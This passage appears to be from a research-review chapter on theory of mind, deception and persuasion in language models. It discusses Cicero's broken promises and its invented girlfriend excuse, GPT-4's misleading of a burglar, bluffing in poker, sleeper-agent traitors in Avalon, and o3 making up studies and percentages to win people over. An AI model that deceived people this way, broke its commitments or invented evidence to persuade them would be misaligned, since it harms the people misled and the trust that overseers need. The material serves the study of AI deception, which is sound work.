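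If the seller added feinting buyers to his list, he would become the sceptical seller. He would then need to worry about a buyer who models a sceptical seller, and she is not on the new list. To include a buyer who models him exactly as he is, he would need a model of himself, including the list she is on. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, describe this as an agent having to model itself from someone else's perspective, outside the hierarchy of models. They attribute this limit to the paradox of self-reference and say that all recursive models share it.

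A shallow agent can protect itself from a deeper one even though its ability to understand that agent is limited. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random is safe from an opponent of any depth. A seller who always charges 5 for each fruit can't be misled by a feint, though he gives up profit he could make from honest buyers. An agent may also notice that its predictions keep failing, which is the idea behind the anomaly detector in *ℵ-IPOMDP*.

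### What happens without words

The agents in these games know a lot about each other. The seller knows exactly what each walk costs the buyer and has to work out only one number. Each side also has a fixed idea of how deeply the other reasons. In most real negotiations, people have to guess all of this.

The largest omission from the fruit and rock-paper-scissors games is language, since none of the agents has to compose a believable sentence or interpret one. The buyer's feint required a wasted trip, but saying "I don't care for oranges" would take her no effort. A seller who expected every buyer to say this would ignore it, but people are often less guarded. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, which formalizes lying for agents that can reason about other minds only to a limited depth, cites the theory that people assume by default that others are telling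 the truth. A speaker can also give reasons, answer questions and change the subject, and a listener can ask for details and check them later.

In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues let people send each other signals in the Mod game. Players could have scored more and finished faster by cooperating, but most of them lied instead, and they usually used second-order theory of mind at most.

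In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against each other under evolutionary pressure, and researchers read the reflections the models wrote about their strategy. In one condition, Google's Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of its turns.

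## Language models that mislead opponents in tests and games

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by combining a planner with a language model. Seven players each command a European power, and a player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A player can seldom advance without someone else's support, so everyone needs allies, but the rules do not oblige anyone to keep an agreement.

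Meta entered Cicero in an anonymous online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). The researchers told the other players only after the experiment that they had faced a program. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players had tried to identify the program to attack it.

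### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do this turn, based on the board and the conversations so far. It also predicts what the others expect Cicero to do.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL repeatedly revises these predictions. It looks for moves that would serve each player better, while staying close to what people usually do. Cicero then settles on a move for itself and a move to suggest to the player it is writing to.
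3. The language model writes several messages that fit those two moves.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

The planner is there because a program that only imitated people would be easy to trick. An opponent could thank it for agreeing to leave Paris, and it might leave, because in human games players write such messages only after a real agreement.

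Cicero's language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained on general internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. When suggesting a move to another player, Cicero listed moves that the player might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly propose, then picked the one that was best for Cicero. A model of the other player therefore helped determine what Cicero said, but it was mostly a model of moves. The closest Cicero came to attributing a belief was predicting what others expected it to do, which takes only first-order theory of mind.

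Several features were meant to keep Cicero honest. The planner produced a single intended move so that Cicero's messages would match its actions, and a filter checked for messages that departed from the plan. The researchers also trained a separate model to label human messages with the moves they referred to. From that model's training data, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most like lies, based on how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." A drawback of this honesty was that Cicero could reveal a planned attack to its victim.

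### Whether Cicero lied

Meta's researchers claimed that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners," as quoted in the critical essay *We need to talk about Cicero*. The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might choose a different move from one it had discussed but "does not intentionally lie."

In a 2024 survey of AI deception in the journal *Patterns*, Peter Park and colleagues found premeditated deception, broken deals and outright falsehoods in Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they could attack. In another game, Cicero went silent for ten minutes because its servers had failed. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

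Meta's description of the design and Park's examples can both be accurate, because the safeguards covered only a narrow kind of honesty. They tied each message to the moves Cicero was planning at the time, so a promise could become false minutes later if the planner found a better move. The girlfriend remark was an excuse for being away and had nothing to do with moves, so the safeguards could not check it against the plan. It looks like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning a statement made without regard for whether it is true.

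The North Sea promise is harder to excuse, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it made the promise. Either the attack was still in the plan and the filter missed a message that contradicted it, or Cicero changed its plan and then changed it back. In both cases, the planner did not search for a false belief to give England, whereas Donald searches for a lie that will sell the BMW. But Cicero's filters also favoured messages that were predicted to lead the other player to make moves that helped Cicero, so a false promise could have passed the filters partly because it was useful.

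In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games. The people recorded their intended moves before talking, labelled their own lies and marked incoming messages they thought were lies. Software then checked whether players made the moves they had discussed.

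| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the receiver took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it apparently broke its commitments half as often as they did. Both measures are weak evidence. People caught only five of the 45 lies they told each other. About half of the messages that the software flagged as broken commitments were not, and the software could not detect false offers of an alliance, a kind of promise that Meta's safeguards also missed.

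People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They labeled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (roughly 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (roughly 2%).

Cicero's success does not show that its lies, or even its conversation, helped it win. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies could talk normally, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Players using the best form of communication gained about 0.2 supply centres more than those sending random messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that what Cicero says is "not reflective of what it's actually doing." If so, Meta was less successful at tying Cicero's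 words to its plans than it suggested, but Cicero was not winning through clever deceit either.

### Choosing an act that will mislead

Meta tried to prevent deception. In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (PNAS, 2024), Thilo Hagendorff instead tested whether language models could deceive when a task called for it. In one scenario, a burglar asks the model which room contains an expensive item. The model knows the answer and must choose whether to point to that room or another.

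GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, chose the misleading act in 99.16% of Hagendorff's simple scenarios, such as pointing a burglar to the wrong room. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that older models, such as GPT-3's text-davinci-003, failed even in simple cases. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so pointing to the wrong room would send him to the right one. The model has to account for what the burglar believes about the model's intentions, which takes second-order theory of mind. GPT-4 chose correctly 71.46% of the time when Hagendorff had it reason step by step. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and these scores are now mainly of interest as an early sign of the ability to deceive.

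They show that GPT-4 could recognise a misleading act, but it might have done so without thinking about the burglar's beliefs. Its training text contains many stories in which someone sends a villain the wrong way, and it could have followed the pattern. The same doubt affects the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children, on which language models had also begun to score well. Keller and Eisenmann review the main findings:

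- Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed as well as people on false-belief tasks. Critics replied that it had probably seen those tasks in training.
- Kosinski used 40 new tasks, which an assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written by hand. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.
- Chen and colleagues also wrote new tests, covering a wider range of theory-of-mind abilities. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.
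- Van Duijn and colleagues found that large models passed a second-order version of the Sally-Anne test but did not always cope when the story changed.

New stories prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but they may still contain cues that give the answer away. Tomer Ullman tested this by making small changes that reverse the correct answer. In a classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate, as though the mismatched label were enough.

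Pi and colleagues suggested instead that the model knew too little about transparent bags. When they spelled out that the person could see what was inside, many errors disappeared. This is a good reason not to treat Ullman's results as proof that models cannot represent beliefs. But it does not show that the models solved the original tasks by representing beliefs, because a sentence saying that someone can see the popcorn is itself a strong cue to the answer.

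### Reading opponents at poker

A game that lasts for hours lets a model learn about a particular opponent, unlike a short story. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em against each other in sessions of 100 hands. They varied whether the agents could keep a notes file between hands and whether their instructions included poker strategy advice, and ran five sessions of each combination.

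Lin and Hou distinguished plain bluffs, in which an agent raises with a weak hand against any opponent, from targeted bluffs, in which it does so because it expects that particular opponent to fold. One agent noted that an opponent named Doyle folded under pressure late in a hand. It then raised three times in a row with a nine and a six, and Doyle folded.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Hands with a plain bluff | Hands with a targeted bluff |
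|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| yes | no | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| no | yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| no | no | 19.8% | 0% |

Another copy of Claude graded the agents' models of their opponents from 0 to 5. A label such as "aggressive player" scored 2, a prediction of what an opponent would do in some situation scored 3, and a remark about what the opponent thought of the agent scored 5. Agents with notes typically moved from labels to predictions within 15 hands, and many went on to reach the highest level. Agents without notes scored 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour, and that it emerged without prompting.

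That conclusion is too strong, because the grades were based on the notes. Lin and Hou had forbidden the other agents to write any, so those agents would have scored 0 however well they understood their opponents. The lack of notes may also explain the absence of targeted bluffs, since it is hard to show why an agent bluffed without a record of what it expected. Agents without strategy advice also had some prompting, since they were told to keep track of their opponents.

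The agents' play is better evidence. In the sessions with strategy advice, agents with notes followed a standard chart of opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without, so the notes, or the act of writing them, changed how the agents played. It is less clear that they helped the agents exploit their opponents. Only 31 of 56 descriptions of opponents pointed in the right direction, about what guessing would achieve, although the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of opponents who played unusually.

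Lin and Hou suggest adding agents that reflect on their opponents but cannot keep what they write. Another useful test would be to swap an agent's notes on its two opponents halfway through a session. If the notes guide its bluffing, the agent should start bluffing the wrong player.

### Hidden roles in Avalon and Werewolf

In the game Avalon, a majority of loyal players try to complete three of five missions, while a few secret traitors can sabotage any mission they join. A traitor who lets the early missions succeed can earn the others' trust and do more damage later. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play 188 games, and in 18 of them varied how long the copies reasoned before acting. Traitors let early missions succeed in none of the six games with little reasoning, five of the six with a medium amount, and four of the six with the most.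 However, they also let early missions succeed in 36% of 76 other five-player games with little reasoning.

More reasoning therefore seems to favour delayed sabotage, though the samples are small. Delaying makes sense only because the other players will draw conclusions from a successful mission. But this "sleeper agent" strategy is also standard among human players, so the models may have reproduced it from their training text instead of working it out.

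In a run of 50 games, the agents kept notes on each other from one game to the next. The two players with the best reputations took part in about 46% more approved missions than the two with the worst. This trust had little basis, because all five players were copies of the same model and the game assigned roles at random each time. An agent's honesty in one game was therefore no evidence that it would be loyal in the next. One agent eventually warned that it "can be a trap" to rely on past games.

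Mittal (2026) designed the game in *Triadic Werewolf* to separate modelling other players from reacting to cues. In ordinary Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them, and a model can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious. Mittal added a Jester. If the Jester is voted out, the Jester wins and everyone else loses, so voting for the most suspicious player may now be the most dangerous choice.

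Villagers played by GPT-4.1 won all 11 games without a Jester but 35% of comparable games with one. In the 60 main games, which also used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%.

The villagers may have had little chance of spotting the Jester. When another model read the transcripts and guessed each player's role, it recognised the Jester only 25% of the time, no better than random guessing. The werewolves' mistakes are more revealing because werewolves know who their partner is, so any other suspicious-looking player must be either innocent or the Jester. Removing an innocent player is a small gain, but removing the Jester loses the game immediately, so a werewolf should vote for someone less suspicious. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped to vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, even though the instructions warned against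 voting for someone merely because they looked suspicious.

These models were behind the best by 2026, so newer ones may avoid the mistake. But the result shows that a model can get a perfect score in a deception game by following a single cue. DeepSeek's Jester did learn something subtler. After writing down lessons from each game, it went from winning three games in ten to seven. Some of its lessons distinguished which behaviour would make it look like a werewolf and which like a villager.

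Models can also mislead each other outside games. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that models told to deceive other AI agents changed those agents' decisions more than models told to persuade or threaten them.

### Bullshitters or deceivers?

Clark and Bringsjord would not call any of these language models a deceiver. In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, they argue that a sophist needs beliefs about what the audience thinks before hearing an argument and what it will probably think afterwards. They call a language model an "artificial bullshitter" because it only predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns, and so has no beliefs, intentions or concern for truth. In their view, a person who uses one as an instrument to spread a fallacy is the deceiver.

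They consider the objection that this relies on an unclear idea of belief. If a machine must store its beliefs as sentences, why don't the sentences in a language model's instructions count? And wouldn't such a strict standard mean people have no beliefs either?

Clark and Bringsjord give two replies. First, people think before they speak. If someone hears that all zeepers are meepers and that Ellie is a zeeper, that information is in their mind before anyone asks whether Ellie is a meeper, and it is separate from the answer. Second, a neural network contains only numbers. The lying machine stores "Daniel believes that all zeepers are meepers" as a formula that preserves the sentence's structure, but a language model turns it into numbers and, they argue, irreversibly loses its content.

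The second reply would count equally against the lying machine and people. The computer that runs the machine also stores its formulas as numbers, and nobody has found formulas in a brain. Some of the computer's numbers count as a formula because of how the program uses them. Experiments are needed to find out whether numbers in a language model play a similar role.

The first reply suggests looking for content that exists inside the model before its answer and separately from it. Keller and Eisenmann describe examples. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first arrived at Texas internally and then went from Texas to Austin. In similar work on poems, researchers found that a model had picked out possible rhymes before it began to write the line.

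Bürger and colleagues recorded the activity in a middle layer of the small model Llama-3-8B while it processed true and false statements. They fitted a linear classifier, which checks whether a weighted sum of the recorded values passes a threshold. It distinguished new lies from truths with 94% accuracy. So the model contains information about whether a statement is true, even if it goes on to write something false. This does not establish that the information affects what the model writes.

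Researchers have tested whether language models contain representations of other people's beliefs and whether they use them. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang could read from a model's internal activity what a character in a story believed, separately from what was true. When they altered that activity, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed dramatically. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models contain nothing that functions as a belief about someone else's belief. However, the study used short stories, and it does not show that a model uses such a representation when it bluffs at poker.

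The charge of bullshit suits Cicero's claim about a girlfriend, but it fits GPT-4's directions to the burglar less well. A speaker who did not care where the valuable item was would have pointed the burglar to the right room about half the time. GPT-4 almost never did, so its choice depended on the truth, as a liar's does.

None of these models came up with the aim of deceiving on its own, because Hagendorff's scenarios supplied the goal of protecting the item and the games rewarded players for misleading each other. That does not settle whether the models intended to deceive, since a salesman whose manager orders him to lie about a car's brakes still intends to deceive the buyer. *AI Deception* defines deception by its outcome, so a successful poker bluff counts whatever happens inside the model. A hallucination does not count, because the model gains nothing from how anyone responds to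 the falsehood.

Ward and colleagues propose a more demanding test of intention, which a researcher could adapt to the burglar story. The researcher would add that the item is now in a locked safe the burglar cannot open, and that the model would otherwise prefer to answer truthfully. A model that had pointed to the wrong room to protect the item would no longer have a reason to do so, while one that had merely learned to misdirect burglars would probably continue.

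Clark and Bringsjord expect future systems to combine the lying machine's explicit beliefs and intentions with a language model's fluency, and to be true sophists. They name Cicero as a precursor. A researcher could check such a system's messages against what it had stored, as with Donald. With a language model alone, the closest equivalent is whatever notes or reasoning it writes, and these may not have determined its choice.

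## Whether a persuader needs a model of the listener

A language model can win at poker or Avalon without understanding its opponents, so winning is weak evidence that it modelled them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a model directly, using a persuasion game called MindGames. The game tests *planning theory of mind*, the use of a causal model of someone's mind to find out what they think and choose what to say to change their mind. A salesman needs this if he asks a buyer what she cares about and builds his pitch around her answers, but not if he gives every buyer the same speech. The false-belief tests that language models had begun to pass only require predicting what a character will do.

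### Winning with part of the truth

A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. Each player likes some of the three things and may dislike or be indifferent to the others, and prefers the proposal whose effects have the highest total value to them. The persuader wins if the target ends up choosing the persuader's favourite.

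In the researchers' example, the persuader wants A, but the target initially prefers C. The table gives in bold the four facts the target is missing, and fills in the other five with values that fit the rules. The target likes all three things, and an effect it doesn't know about counts as zero.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Target's total at first | After two facts | After all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
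| A | 0 | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | **+1** | **+1** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | **−1** | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To win, the persuader must tell the target that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe. Either fact alone produces only a tie, and a program playing the target then keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader also says that B speeds up development and raises trust, the target chooses B. Every game has this structure, so a persuader who reveals every fact loses.

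A persuader palters if it knows what the target likes and wins with true statements that leave the target wrongly thinking A is its best option. If the persuader never learns what the target likes, it cannot know that B would suit the target better, so it may win without deceiving anyone in the mentalist sense.

In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, while in the *hidden* condition it has to find this out by talking to the target.

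Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, the target needs to hear two and must not hear two others, while the remaining five make no difference because it already knows them. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result is highest, at 7.5%, when *n* is six.

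Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They changed the target each time:

| Target | Persuader | Won with mind hidden | Won with mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | people | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing assigned roles | people | 34% | 35% |
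| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | people | 37% | 54% |

### A target that answers only what it is asked

The program in the first experiment accepts any facts it is given and chooses the proposal with the highest total. It discloses its information and preferences only when the persuader asks. Flattery and eloquence have no effect on it. A language model, GPT-4o, sorts the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions, and fixed rules determine the rest.

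When the program's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, slightly fewer than the 6.1 people asked, but it disclosed 5.3 facts to their 2.5. In one published conversation, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up progress and raising public trust, both of which the program disliked. o3 didn't ask what the program liked until its fourth message. It then disclosed how all three proposals would affect safety, and lost.

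The human results came from an earlier study of 124 people, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview also did no better than chance in that study when the target's mind was hidden, though it won 78% of games when the target's mind was revealed. In the hidden games, o1-preview gave away an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people gave away 0.5. People won none of their games on the first turn, 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, as one would expect if they were using what they learned. The language models did about as well with one message as with eight.

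Moore and colleagues interpret these results as a difference in style. They suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, so people notice what they don't know about a target and ask. o3 may only have learned associations between what people say and what tends to persuade them. Such associations could be enough when the target's mental states are revealed. In the example, a persuader could win by mentioning what the target would like about A and dislike about C, without considering what the target would do if it heard about B.

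The variations of the hidden game in the 2025 study complicate this account. Moore and colleagues had each model play 20 games of each version. Hinting to o1-preview that it might ask about the target's preferences did not help it win. Seeing an example of a successful game raised its success rate from 20% to 60%, and having to choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question raised it to 80%. So o1-preview could use the answers when it asked for them. Weaker models such as GPT-4o also asked more questions in these versions, in some cases asking everything they needed to in every game, but won no more often. Asking questions and using the answers therefore seem to be separate abilities, and o1-preview mainly lacked the inclination to ask.

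Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it shows that a persuader has an accurate model of the other person. That is reasonable up to a point, since a salesman who never wonders what the buyer wants is not modelling her. But an AI model that wins 80% of games after a change of format has more theory of mind than its score in the original game suggests.

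The human results also need careful interpretation. People did no better when they could see what the target knew and liked, and they still asked 3.4 questions per game even though the answers were on the screen. Some never won, while a minority won every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions, so the average win rate of 29% partly measures how well people understood a complicated game. Beating random guessing also doesn't prove that someone has a rich model of other minds, because a fixed routine of asking what the target knows and likes, then adding up the totals, would be enough to win.

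In the 2026 paper, the researchers concede that o3 may have failed for other reasons. It may plan poorly over many steps, lose track of who knows what, or cope badly with a partner that breaks the ordinary rules of conversation by never offering anything. GPT-4o may also have misread some messages. A person who checked 74 messages found that GPT-4o had missed eight of 34 disclosures, and the program does not react to facts that GPT-4o misses.

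### When the listeners were people

In the second experiment, people replaced the program. Each was told what to like and dislike and earned a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. For example, the researchers asked whether they wanted language models to be developed faster, slower or at the same speed. Targets did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

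o3 now did better than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but the lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's mind. With minds hidden, it won 51% of games against people in assigned roles, compared with 6% against the program.

These percentages come from small samples because Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half of the completed games. A game works as designed only if the target starts with the expected choice, since a target who already prefers A needs no persuading. In the second experiment, the opening choices of 182 of 366 targets did not match their assigned values. In the third, 224 of 370 did not match the values inferred from the survey. o3 had the most games discarded for this reason. Its 94% success rate is based on 17 wins in the 18 games that were kept, out of 83 it completed in that condition.

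The targets made their opening choices before reading any messages, so o3 cannot have caused the mismatches. But so few games were left that the results depend on which ones are counted. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still did significantly better than people when minds were revealed, and its lead in the third experiment's hidden games also became significant. In that experiment, o3's benefit from seeing the target's mind was no longer significant.

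That benefit is these experiments' most direct evidence on whether information about a listener helps to persuade real people. Human persuaders gained almost nothing from the information in the second experiment (34% to 35%), and their larger gain in the third (37% to 54%) could have been chance. o3's gain in the second experiment (51% to 66%) could also have been chance, since its rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 36 if the games are treated as independent. The experiments therefore don't show that knowing the target's mind helped much, but they are too small to rule that out.

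### How o3 won

Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational program would have chosen given the conversations in the second experiment. When minds were hidden, it would have chosen the persuader's favourite in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So human persuaders, like o3, weren't planning the exact disclosures the program required. They had shown some ability to do so in the first experiment, but evidently didn't need it to persuade other people.

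Part of the difference comes from the program keeping its original choice when options tie. In the example, a target who hears only that A speeds up development now rates A and C equally. The program would stay with C, but a person who sees that the other player wants A may agree to it because they lose nothing by switching. Across the second experiment, human targets made the same choice as the program would have in 61% of games. In another 20%, they chose differently but did equally well on the information they had. In the remaining 19%, they did better than the program would have, measured by their assigned values and the full facts, so they were not simply being fooled into bad decisions.

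People also volunteer more information. A target who asks "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" has revealed what she cares about without being asked. o3 uses such information well once it has it, so talkative targets may have made up for its failure to ask. This can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used the information to pick the right facts would have convinced the program as well.

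In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 disclosed 4.4 facts on average and asked only 0.4 questions, while human persuaders disclosed 1.9 and asked 1.6. The pattern was similar in the third experiment. o3's messages were also more than twice as long as the humans'. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, which people tolerated and may even have found persuasive.

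o3 flooded its listeners with information, but the paper's own statistical checks suggest this is probably not why it won. After adjusting for who the persuader was, the number of different facts disclosed had no clear relationship with success in either experiment. Longer messages went with less success in the second experiment, and o3's lead in that experiment's hidden games remained after adjusting for both message length and the number of facts.

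The published conversations suggest another possibility, which is that o3 may persuade people by making up evidence. One target in the second experiment pointed out that proposal A for a school lunch menu would improve animal welfare and keep student choice high. o3 replied that, according to "studies," too many choices lead children to throw away food from up to a fifth of trays. The target then switched to o3's proposal. In the third experiment, o3 told someone that one ocean-energy plan would raise local biodiversity by at least 20% and that another would cut energy output by about 18%. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect something, and it included no studies or percentages.

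o3 had apparently made these details up. They resemble Cicero's remark about a girlfriend more than a calculated lie, because nothing suggests that o3 had checked whether they were true. They also did not depend on knowing anything about the listener beyond the objection she had just raised. Moore and colleagues do not report how often o3 did this, so it is impossible to say how many of its wins depended on invention. A fairer comparison with human persuaders would limit both to the facts in the game.

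The results support the paper's main conclusion that persuading people doesn't take the kind of planning that the program required. They don't show that o3 persuaded people without a model of them, because it responded to what its targets said and had made good use of a description of the target's mind in the first experiment.

### What newer models can plan

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of planning. Each model received a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model could not talk to Liam, so it moved people and objects between rooms to control what each character saw. It might bring Liam and Ava into the break room, send Liam out, and then move Ava. Harder goals involved second-order beliefs or several beliefs at once.

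There were 600 tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did the same tasks by dragging characters around a screen. For each task, the researchers also had the models read a story in which the goal had already been achieved and answer questions about what everyone believed. The table shows the tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
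|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The first three models could usually work out who believed what, but often failed to create those beliefs in others. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to outperform the human participants. So an inability to plan changes in other people's beliefs is not a lasting limit of language models, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest of them.

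But the task didn't require the model to ask questions, which is what o3 found hardest. The characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs followed from what they had seen. In that respect the task resembles MindGames with the target's mind revealed. GPT-5's success makes it more likely that newer models would do well at planning disclosures, but it is little evidence of whether they would find out what the target wants before trying to persuade them.

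Slater and colleagues also found that models, like people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which they call a positive signal for alignment. The signal is weak because false beliefs are harder to create due to the need to keep a character from seeing something, not any reluctance to deceive. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

### Giving the persuader a record of the listener

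If language models don't reliably track what a listener thinks on their own, a programmer can make them do it. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a persuader that estimates the listener's state of mind before each reply. Like Donald, the car dealer, it uses a belief-desire-intention design, but it infers the listener's beliefs from the conversation instead of receiving them from a programmer.

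The program scores the listener's desire as −1 if the listener is unwilling to do what the persuader wants, 0 if hesitant and 1 if willing. It represents beliefs as short statements for or against the proposal, such as "uncertain about the benefit of the activity." Both are first-order attributions. People and language models had labelled 504 persuasive conversations this way, keeping each objection on record until someone had dealt with it. The program uses 404 of them as a library of past experience.

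Before replying, it goes through these steps:

1. It summarises the latest exchange and finds the five most similar moments in the library.
2. It estimates the listener's desire by averaging the language model's own probabilities with the proportions among those five examples.
3. It retrieves examples that match the estimated desire and uses them as a guide for writing down the listener's beliefs.
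4. It chooses one of nine strategies, such as telling a personal story or making a logical argument, again by combining the model's judgement with similar examples.

In one case, Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview, and John says he isn't sure how relevant it is. Four of the five retrieved examples involved an unwilling listener. Suppose the fifth involved a hesitant listener, and the model alone gave "unwilling" a probability of 30% and "hesitant" 60%. Averaging these probabilities with the shares among the examples gives (30 + 80)/2 = 55% for "unwilling" and (60 + 20)/2 = 40% for "hesitant," so the examples make "unwilling" the more likely of the two.

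Ma and colleagues added this procedure to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared its accuracy on the other 100 conversations with that of the same model on its own and of GPT-5:

| Prediction | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with the procedure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's desire | 50.4% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| Listener's beliefs | 38.6% | 54.6% | 21.8% |
| Persuader's next strategy | 21.4% | 39.8% | 22.8% |

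The improvement over Qwen3-8B alone is large, but the lead over GPT-5 on beliefs may reflect familiarity with the labels more than better understanding. GPT-5 wrote that John considered studying online privacy unnecessary and preferred to focus on digital infrastructure. That is a sensible reading of his remark, but the official label was "uncertain." The small model had seen examples of the labellers' phrasing, and GPT-5 had not. Similarly, a strategy counted as correct only if it matched what the persuader in the original conversation did next, which may not have been the most effective choice.

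The researchers also tried the persuader on people. Six volunteers played listeners in conversations about buying products, joining community activities and emotional support, and five graduate students in linguistics judged the results. They rated the new program more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%. Against GPT-5 prompted to reason step by step, the figures were 43% and 36%. The program had a larger advantage in identifying what the listener was thinking.

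Onlookers made these judgements, and nobody measured whether the volunteers had changed their minds. Unlike GPT-5, the program had a menu of strategies and a library of examples as well as a record of the listener. Ma and colleagues conclude that perceiving the listener's state of mind more accurately "directly translates" into more effective conversations. To show that, they would have needed to test a version with the same menu and library but no estimates of desire and belief.

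Their library also reflects how few questions persuaders tend to ask. Questions meant to discover the listener's concerns made up under 5% of the labelled strategies, so a program that imitates these examples will mostly talk rather than ask, as o3 did.

ToMAP, a 2025 system by Han, Liu and You, models the listener. Ma and colleagues describe it as simulating the listener's possible rebuttals and attitudes to make the persuader more effective.

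Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tried to adapt the message without an explicit model of the listener. They had language models argue for false facts to other language models, using tactics such as repetition, flattery and appeals to authority, and then trained the persuaders to favour whatever had worked. When the trained models chose their own tactics, two of the three improved by less than two percentage points and the third got worse. Telling an untrained model which tactic to use often helped more than this training. For example, telling one model to exploit the "fluency effect" raised its success rate from 29% to 41%.

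### Listeners made of probabilities

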